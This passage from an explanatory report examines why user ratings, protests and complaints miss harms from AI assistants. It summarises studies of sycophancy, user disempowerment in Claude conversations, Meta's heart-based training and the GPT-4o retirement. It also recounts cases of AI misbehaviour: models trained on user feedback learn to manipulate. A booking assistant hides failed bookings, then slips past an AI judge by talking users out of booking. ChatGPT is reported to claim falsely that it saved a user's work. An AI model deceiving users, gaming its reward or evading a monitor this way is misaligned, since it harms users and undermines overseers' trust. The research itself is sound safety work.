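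Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends work published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had people in the United States, Britain and India talk to models about public policy, finance and health. It measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or decisions. A test like this would be more likely to catch the action-advice model. It could still miss a model that manipulates one person in 50, unless the researchers recruited enough people of the kind it manipulates and analysed their results separately.

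Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by mixing public safety-training examples into every round, up to 75% of the data in some runs. This did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy setting. It improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, however, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the added examples had worked.

Their other approach used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge detected most of the bad answers, but the model learned to give them anyway. The team thinks this happened because mildly indulgent answers got past the judge and earned better ratings than stricter ones, and the model generalised from this that more indulgent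 answers would earn even better ratings. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting nearly every therapy conversation.

The booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings once the judge was in place, but it tried harder to put users off booking. When a user wanted tickets to an international film festival, it remarked that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. The judge let such answers through, although the researchers had told it that hiding an error counts as deception. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the reward for manipulation in place. The new behaviour was arguably worse for the developer, since customers will eventually discover a false booking but may never realise that the assistant talked them out of a trip.

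Asking the model to reason in writing before answering did not help much either. It nearly always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme case, the user's profile said thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill him, and 19 of 20 answers still recommended it. These written explanations may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers, and they would be poor evidence of good behaviour.

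### Objections to the simulation

The researchers decided what the simulated users would like. In the overspending version of the therapy setting, for example, they told the rating model that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore shows what training may do if some real people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do. A language model also did most of the harm scoring.

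The size of the model is a lesser worry, because Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Even the largest is small for a commercial assistant, but the behaviour persisted in the larger models.

The paper responds to doubts about realism by arguing that the simulated users need only resemble a small minority of people whose ratings can be gamed. It gives several reasons to expect such a minority: people enjoy having their opinions confirmed, they rate answers before seeing the consequences, they cannot see everything an assistant does, and some may corrupt the ratings on purpose.

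This is a good reply to the objection that most users are sensible, but it assumes that the minority's ratings are consistent enough to learn from. In the simulation, every gameable user in a given topic followed the same instruction, and every conversation got a score. Real users rate very few answers, and the same person may reward flattery one day and resent it the next. A large company has far more data to overcome that noise, but the simulation does not show whether it has enough.

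There is also some evidence that simulated users are too easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models' conversations with people and with simulated users. The simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, increasingly so as the conversation went on, while the people were less sycophantic than the models. The study measured what users wrote rather than how they rated answers, and the therapy experiment mostly used single exchanges, so the finding weakens the 2% result only a little.

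Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues, as evidence from real people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually the judgments of paid raters. Wen and colleagues reported that it made models better at convincing people that an answer was right, but no better at answering correctly. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), has since weakened that support. Chandna and colleagues found that the training had cut stories so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have known the answer to the question it was asked, and that the system scoring its answers had not seen the story. When they fixed these and some smaller problems, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

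They repeated only one of the experiments, and without the human participants. They still believe that training on feedback rewards misleading answers, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Carroll worked on both the 2024 experiment and this criticism, so he was criticizing evidence that had supported his own view.

### Later experiments

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) addressed part of the objection about invented preferences. Its simulated audiences consisted of 20 varied characters who were not told to reward anything harmful. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and were trained on whichever version most of the audience preferred. The study tested each model for five kinds of bad behaviour, such as misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation, and the behaviour became more common in nine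 of the ten combinations.

The headline percentages make the increases look much larger than they were. The largest, a 189% rise in disinformation, took one model's rate from 1.7% of social media posts to 4.8%, while the other model's rate on the same task fell. Real people shared some of the simulated audience's taste, since they chose the trained model's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Ordinary preferences can therefore push a model towards dishonesty, though far less than the gameable users in the 2024 study did.

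Another simulation, *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), extends the political setting to several models. Users choose a model, and each model then adjusts to feedback from its own users. If people pick models that share their politics, the models can diverge without needing to infer who a particular user is.

The closest thing to a test on real users comes from Meta, whose Meta AI chatbot lets people attach a heart to an answer. About 0.1% of messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart. They used its predictions as a reward signal for the chatbot, alongside separate signals for helpfulness and safety, and then compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

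The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score fell too. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also began saying goodbye unprompted, because hearts, like thumbs-ups, often come at the end of a conversation. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn.

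The system that predicted hearts also gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to an answer that refuses their request. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety signal to limit this. A milder version, with a third of the weight on hearts, received 9.7% more hearts but was 4% less helpful, which Han and colleagues considered a reasonable tradeoff.

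They reported no lying or targeting of vulnerable users. But they broke down the results by type of conversation, not by type of user, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where dependent users are most likely to be found. They caught the goodbyes because these were silly and appeared in about one answer in 36. Harm confined to one conversation in 5,000, as in the example above, would be over 100 times rarer, and the person receiving it would see it as ordinary kindness.

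## What users' ratings of Claude show about harmful conversations

Williams and colleagues simulated the users who rewarded harmful answers, but Anthropic has thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users of Claude. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* with the outside researchers Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. The paper reports that users mostly approve of conversations that may be harming them.

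The harm in question is disempowerment. The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. It calls these distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments and distorted actions. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of someone having trouble with a partner. If Claude agrees without question that the partner is manipulative, she may come away with a false belief about him. If it tells her to put protecting herself ahead of talking things through, it may displace values she holds. If it drafts an angry message and she sends it as written, she has done something she might not have done alone.

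A transcript seldom shows whether any of this happened. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to disempowerment, and graded it as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected is mild, endorsing a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. Relying on help is not disempowering in itself, since a sailor who gets GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where he wants.

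### How common these conversations are

To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers randomly sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not users had rated them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as routine coding help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,000.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential was more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. On a service that handled 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about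 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Some users also wrote things that suggested the harm had occurred. The study calls these cases actualized. It found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of actions in 0.018%, and of value judgments in none. These are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

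All these figures are rough. On 50 conversations that a person also graded, Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one grade 96% of the time. A more serious problem is that the false beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Opus had only the user's account, so it could judge whether Claude had been overconfident about a boyfriend's motives, for example, but not whether Claude had been wrong about them.

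### What users approved of

The findings on approval come from a separate collection of 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. In August 2025, about 1% of the rated conversations contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, about 20 times the rate in ordinary conversations in December 2025. The rate may have fallen between those months, and people are also more likely to rate conversations that stand out.

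Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the whole collection. Sharma and colleagues used this overall positivity rate as the baseline and compared the conversations of concern with it:

| Form | Positivity with moderate or severe potential | Positivity in actualized cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Distorted value judgments | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
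| Distorted actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The baseline approval rate is nearly 80%, so the middle column means that users approved of at least roughly four in five of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Thumbs-downs are therefore a poor place to look for these conversations. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 rated conversations have such potential and that users approve of 85% of those 500 (both figures are invented). Only 75 of the 500 will be among the 2,020 thumbs-downs. A reviewer who reads only thumbs-downs will miss the other 425 and will find such potential in 3.7% of the conversations, compared with 5% in a random sample of rated conversations.

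The low ratings in the right-hand column are less surprising than they look, because the definitions made them very likely. Under the grading instructions, an action counted as distorted only if the user had taken it because of Claude and then expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that it did not reflect their own judgment. The same problem affects value judgments, and for those the researchers also found no clear example on which to check the grader. Anthropic claims in its summary that users tend to rate conversations poorly when they seem to have acted on Claude's output. That is too broad, because someone who sent a message Claude had written and was pleased with the result would not have counted.

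A user counted as having distorted beliefs if he wrote that a false belief had grown stronger or that he had acted on it, whether or not he expressed regret. Users in the December sample told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or lost money over what they now believed. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. People who had apparently been misled were more satisfied than the average rater, which is the most informative result in the study.

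These users do not notice the harm, which is the first step in the reporting chain. A thumbs-up from them counts as evidence that the conversation went well, which is worse for the developer than a missing complaint, which would give no evidence either way.

Between December 2024 and October 2025, the monthly positivity rate rose from 72.8% to 83.7%. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also rose, particularly after May 2025. A developer using the positivity rate to measure safety would have seen steady improvement. The researchers could not say why the potential for harm increased. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual. It also occurred within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of it. The mix of people giving ratings may have changed too. If fewer people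 complained about failed programs as Claude got better at coding, the positivity rate would rise and personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

The researchers also looked at usage for evidence of what users want. In months when more of the rated conversations were about mental health, a larger share of those conversations had disempowerment potential (a correlation of 0.92). For software development, the correlation was −0.92. This evidence is weak, since any two quantities that rise over the same 14 months will be correlated. Sharma and colleagues point out that the pattern could arise even if users disliked disempowerment in every subject, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

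### Other reasons for the high ratings

The study does not show that disempowerment causes approval. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the practical advice and barely noticed the flattery. Many of the worst conversations lasted dozens of exchanges, and someone who stays that long probably likes the assistant already. Users were not shown a more careful answer, which they might have rated even higher.

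The researchers found the same pattern in every subject they examined, so generous ratings of conversations about people's personal lives can't explain it. If users found harmful conversations unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower in at least one subject.

A larger problem is that a conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Doctors also have great influence over what patients believe and do, and most patients are better off for it. Some of the conversations that Opus flagged presumably contained good, firm advice and deserved their thumbs-up.

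The same doubt affects a test of how such approval might carry over into training. Developers commonly train assistants on the scores of a preference model, a second model that learns from people's choices which answers they are likely to prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, kept the 360 most likely to get one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each 32 times. They then drew several answers at a time and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they drew, the more strongly the preference model's scores influenced the result.

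The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as the number of draws rose. It would have risen if the preference model had tended to score such answers higher than others, and fallen if it had tended to score them lower. The model evidently scored them less favourably than users' ratings would suggest, but it would do little to remove them.

In one test conversation, a user with a report due at five o'clock has not eaten all day and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer, which scored 0.84, orders him to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other, which scored −0.14, gives nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to him. The first answer does him no obvious harm. The researchers found that their grader sometimes gave different scores to answers with identical advice only because one included a phrase such as "you know best", so the test partly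 measured how politely the advice was worded.

### Experiments on flattering and persuasive answers

Experiments can give similar people different answers and compare the results, which Claude's ratings can't do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

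On a seven-point scale, people who got the endorsing chatbot were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about half a point higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by ratings or expected return visits would have picked the one that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

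The other two experiments used imaginary quarrels, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The effects on people's judgment were larger in these experiments. In one of them, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed their judgment just as much.

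Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism in the other group. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their quarrel, in which case greater confidence did them no harm. The imaginary quarrels avoid this problem, but participants had no real friendship at stake in them. All three experiments measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, and none checked whether they later apologised.

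In a lesser-known part of the 2024 study *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models only on correctness instead of human approval. They rewarded the models for answering a question correctly or writing a program that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the models had learned to give the right answer but not to explain it, and judges often marked themselves as unsure. Chandna and colleagues have weakened the study's main result, and the faults they found may affect this one as well. If this result holds, human ratings can fail to reflect real improvements, just as they can fail to reflect harms.

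### Whether users know what they are choosing

Users may understand what they are getting and want it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. The people in these conversations actively asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong, and what to write, and they rarely objected to the reply. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their own judgment. If that is an informed choice, a thumbs-up can be taken at face value, and a developer who overrides it is being paternalistic.

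*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) provides some support for this view. In the study, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. Many of them therefore seem to have wanted company more than advice.

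People can also recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who had noticed the flattery on their own. Some complained that its feedback was meaningless because it praised everything, while others valued the support.

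But people who answer a questionnaire about flattery learn from it what to look for. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, without any hint that the two might differ. The vast majority could not tell them apart. Many of these novices told stories of other chatbots contradicting themselves to agree with the user, yet they missed the same fault while busy with a task. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, so those participants had not knowingly chosen flattery.

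Flattery does not always do harm. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a chatbot similar to ChatGPT on 30 decision tasks. The chatbot was sycophantic on average, yet talking to it made people's choices less polarised. Users who approve of a mildly agreeable assistant may therefore be right to do so.

Whether a user can freely choose to defer to Claude depends on the kind of distortion involved. A tired person can sensibly let Claude plan the afternoon, and someone who hates writing difficult messages can let Claude write them. But nobody can knowingly choose to be mistaken. A man who thanks Claude for confirming that his neighbours are spying on him wants the truth and thinks he has it. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations. Asking users again after a month would help to separate those who are glad that Claude decided for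 them from those who wish it hadn't, but the man who thinks he is being spied on might well still believe it and give another thumbs-up.

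## The protest over GPT-4o's retirement, and who gives feedback

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Thousands of users demanded GPT-4o back, although users had mocked it in April for flattering them. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

### The first removal

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no time to adjust to GPT-4o's retirement. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that an account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5, and that old conversations reopened in the new model. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Reddit user who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes on the post.

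On 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to keep it. Four days later he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025).

Many users had complaints other than the loss of a friend, which was the focus of press coverage. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers a large Reddit forum, where 27% of posts in the GPT-5 period were complaints about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. About three in ten of those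 complaints involved emotional use. Paying customers also objected on principle to losing their choice of model.

### The second removal

GPT-4o remained available to paying users for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

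Journalists disagreed about how many people that was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* estimated 800,000, using 800 million weekly users. TechRadar's figure is too high because the percentage applies to daily users, not weekly ones. But hundreds of millions of people a day were already using ChatGPT in spring 2025, so 100,000 is probably too low.

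The 0.1% also understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because most users could not choose it. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, only people paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to pick it from a sub-menu for each new chat. If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

The number of protest posts is no better as a measure of how many people were affected. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, with the peak around the February retirement. They came from 6,270 accounts, so counting each post as a person would overestimate the number of protesters about tenfold. Even if every account belonged to a daily GPT-4o user, the accounts would make up 6% of such users by the lowest estimate and under 1%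 by the highest, so a count of protesters would still miss most of the people who lost the model.

The protesters still influenced the models that everyone else used. OpenAI said that feedback from "a subset" of paying users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That feedback may have improved both models, but users who wanted GPT-4o back are a poor guide to how much warmth is good for other users.

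### Attachment is not evidence of safety

The attachment and the loss were real. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users were losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend. In Wu's collection, 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o mentioned trust, emotional support or their relationship with the model. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, so the percentage is approximate. Lai warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate, but that is no reason to dismiss thousands of them.

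None of this shows whether GPT-4o was safe for the people who loved it. By February 2026 a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. People briefed on the retirement told the Journal that OpenAI officials were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, a reason the public announcement did not mention. Estrella's account and the plaintiffs' accounts can all be true, because the same warmth may help one person and harm another. But petitions can underrepresent the harm, because people who died could not sign them and someone whose delusion GPT-4o had encouraged might well sign to keep the model.

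The cases against GPT-4o also lack a denominator. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, says that most of its 300 cases involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would probably account for most ChatGPT cases from that period even if it were no more harmful than other models.

The protest over GPT-4o's retirement is consistent with both a harmful model and a helpful one. Some people see it as a warning sign, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. But patients would also protest if a good therapist were taken away from them. A structured evaluation, such as the Common Sense Media comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5, is better evidence about safety than the number of posts.

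### How often people rate, and what they rate

Most users of AI assistants neither protest nor rate anything. The highest rating rate in these sources comes from a product that asked for ratings. In late 2017, Amazon's Alexa asked people who had talked to the chatbot Sounding Board to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about talking to it again. Users rated 43% of conversations lasting at least three turns, according to *Sounding Board* (2018).

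Thumbs buttons get fewer responses. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) gives figures for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta released in 2022. Among users who agreed to share their data, 31% left at least one thumbs rating, and 19% of their conversations contained one. Nam and colleagues found ratings in only 2% of conversations with Google's coding assistant in 2025. The products differ too much for these figures to show a decline over time.

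Morandi and Viswanathan believe that people give feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. BlenderBot's ratings fit that description fairly well. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its answers and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, so only 54% of the ratings were positive. But paid workers who judged a sample of the unrated answers considered 82.5% of them good. Users seem to have been more likely to rate bad answers than good ones, although the workers may also have been more lenient. About 80% of Claude's ratings were positive, which fits the description less well.

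Online reviews similarly tend to cluster at one and five stars, because people with mild opinions seldom write them. Asking every user for a rating probably helps. Users gave a middling 3 or 4 to 37% of the Sounding Board conversations they rated.

Few of BlenderBot's thumbs-downs concerned anything like safety. Users mostly complained that an answer was nonsensical or off topic. They marked 0.1% of answers as inappropriate, which was about one in 20 thumbs-downs. Thumbs-downs could therefore fall because a chatbot gave fewer nonsensical answers, even if it did harm just as often.

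Long conversations also produce more feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) looks for feedback in what users type, such as a reply telling the chatbot that it misunderstood. In a public collection of a million conversations, those with such feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 turns overall. Part of the gap exists because users have to get an answer before they can comment on it.

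There is less evidence about whether raters differ from other users in age, language or task, and a developer may lack the records to find out. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) noted that ChatGPT did not collect users' gender or previous experience with AI. Personality seems to affect ratings a little. More extraverted people gave Sounding Board higher ratings, so its average score depended partly on who was talking to it.

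Even less is known about people who leave without complaining. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice", in which a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere or stay and complain. People complain more when leaving is hard, as it was for users who had spent months building a relationship with GPT-4o or a way of working that relied on it. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about switching to another model or finding another way to carry on. Someone who tried ChatGPT twice and disliked it had little reason to post. When Nam and colleagues compared programmers who kept using Google's assistant with those who stopped, they left out anyone with ten or fewer requests. This excluded about half of all users, including those who gave up almost at once.

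### When 5% of users supply 91% of the ratings

A small group can dominate the ratings if its members use a product more and also rate more of their conversations. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, and the 5% who are heavy users have ten times as many conversations as the others. The heavy users rate 10% of their conversations, while everyone else rates 0.5%.

| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
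|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 9,500 |
| Conversations per user | 100 | 10 |
| Total conversations | 50,000 | 95,000 |
| Share rated | 10% | 0.5% |
| Ratings | 5,000 | 475 |

The heavy users supply 5,000 of the 5,475 ratings, or 91%. If both groups rated 0.5% of their conversations, the heavy users would still supply 34% of the ratings, because each of them has more conversations.

Now suppose heavy users approve of 90% of the conversations they rate and the others approve of 60%. The positivity rate is 87%, even though 95% of users are in the group that approves of only 60%. If an update then annoys that group enough to lower its approval to 40%, the positivity rate falls by less than two points, to just under 86%, which the developer could easily mistake for noise.

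A developer that knows who the heavy users are can correct for this with post-stratification, which means calculating approval separately for each group and weighting the results by the number of users in each. In the example, the corrected approval falls from 61.5% before the update to 42.5% after it, so the problem becomes obvious. The correction assumes that the few light users who rate resemble the many who don't, and it leaves out people who have already stopped using the product.

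### The heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT studies

Heavy users may also differ from others in their well-being. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied this in two ways, focusing mostly on people who talked to ChatGPT by voice.

The first study, of ordinary ChatGPT use, included a November 2024 survey with 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 users of the voice feature on at least one day, and the rest came from a random sample of voice users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Both groups also seemed sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, which gave OpenAI a hint of the August protest nine months before it happened.

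The survey also had a selection problem. People chose whether to answer it, and it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, even though the voice feature had at first been available only on phones. Automated analysis of conversations avoided that problem. It covered about 6,000 power users, mostly English speakers. Most of them rarely or never showed signs of emotional use, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

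The second study was a 28-day trial with 2,539 recruits, of whom 981 completed it. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice personalities, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use, which covers signs of compulsive or unhealthy use.

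By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less. The heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst outcomes on average, socialising less than before and showing more emotional dependence and problematic use. Longer use was also associated with greater loneliness.

The trial can't show that heavy use harmed these people, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Someone whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more often. People who socialised less at the start used it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The link between time spent and the change in socialising was stronger, at −0.22, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how much participants' socialising changed. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so even the average changes may have had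 nothing to do with ChatGPT. And more than 60% of recruits did not complete the trial, which could have skewed the results in either direction.

To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of use, for instance by capping some participants at ten minutes a day. Whether or not heavy use does harm, if heavy users supply most of a developer's ratings, a high positivity rate mainly reflects the approval of the group with the worst average outcomes in this trial.

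## ChatGPT complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, and what silence proves

Complaining to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an agency that enforces consumer-protection law, takes far more effort than clicking a thumbs button, and few ChatGPT users do it. In October 2025 the magazine WIRED reported on 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025, that it had obtained through a public-records request. Seven alleged severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises, while most of the others were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription.

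The problem may be much larger than seven complaints in about two and a half years suggest. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and the same month OpenAI published an estimate implying that about 560,000 of them a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations with it.

### Who complained, and about what

Two other news outlets made their own requests, and their counts should not be added to WIRED's. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on 93 complaints about ChatGPT from one year. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints about several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Some came from people who had confused xAI with a cryptocurrency service. The collections also overlap, since WIRED and Gizmodo both appear to have the same complaint from a mother in Utah.

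A mother contacted the FTC in March 2025 about her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. Her report reached the FTC because someone other than the user noticed the harm. It is written in the third person, presumably by whoever took it down, and includes none of the conversation.

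Other people complained on their own behalf, often after they began to doubt what ChatGPT told them. A user in Virginia had gone more than 24 hours without sleep because they feared being assassinated, and wanted OpenAI to treat the complaint "not as feedback-but as a formal harm report".

A complaint from Pennsylvania describes behavior like that of the simulated booking assistant that learned to hide its errors. ChatGPT told a chronically ill subscriber that it had saved hours of their writing and was contacting human support every hour. According to the complaint, neither was true, and when the user asked for the work back, they received mostly blank documents and fragments. The user might well have given ChatGPT a thumbs-up a day earlier, before discovering the problem.

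Even counting the mental health complaints takes judgment. A user in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing more than 240 ideas and a "soulprint". Gizmodo printed this among the mental health complaints, but a clerk could reasonably classify it as an intellectual property complaint. One of FedScoop's complainants described uncontrollable shaking after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, so a count of psychological injuries would include harm from losing access to a model as well as harm from using one. A count of delusions would leave out the people who told the FTC that ChatGPT's advice had made a puppy sick or burned someone's skin.

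Neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify the complaints. Some rest on weak evidence, such as the report that ChatGPT had "admitted" it was programmed to deceive users, since a sycophantic model might generate that admission for anyone who suggested it.

Juliana Henderson, an FTC spokesperson, told FedScoop that the agency does not respond to each complaint. It uses them to direct investigations and inform consumers about fraud trends. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2026). Even if all of FedScoop's 200 complaints had arrived that year, there would have been only one for every 15,000 fraud reports. An agency that ranked problems purely by the number of complaints would give chatbots low priority.

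The FTC can order companies to provide information for a study without waiting for complaints, even when it has no specific law enforcement purpose. It used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, about chatbots' effects on children (FTC, 2025). In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

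### What OpenAI found when it looked

OpenAI's figure is an estimate of prevalence, the share of users or conversations with a problem. It is measured on a representative sample, so it counts cases whether or not anyone complained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations after the company released GPT-5 in August 2025.

The company published the results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

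| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A problem can be extremely rare among ChatGPT users and still affect many people. OpenAI called conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare" and did not convert its percentages into numbers of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them using the company's figure of 800 million weekly users. The result was 560,000 people for the first row and 1.2 million for each of the others, with some people in more than one group.

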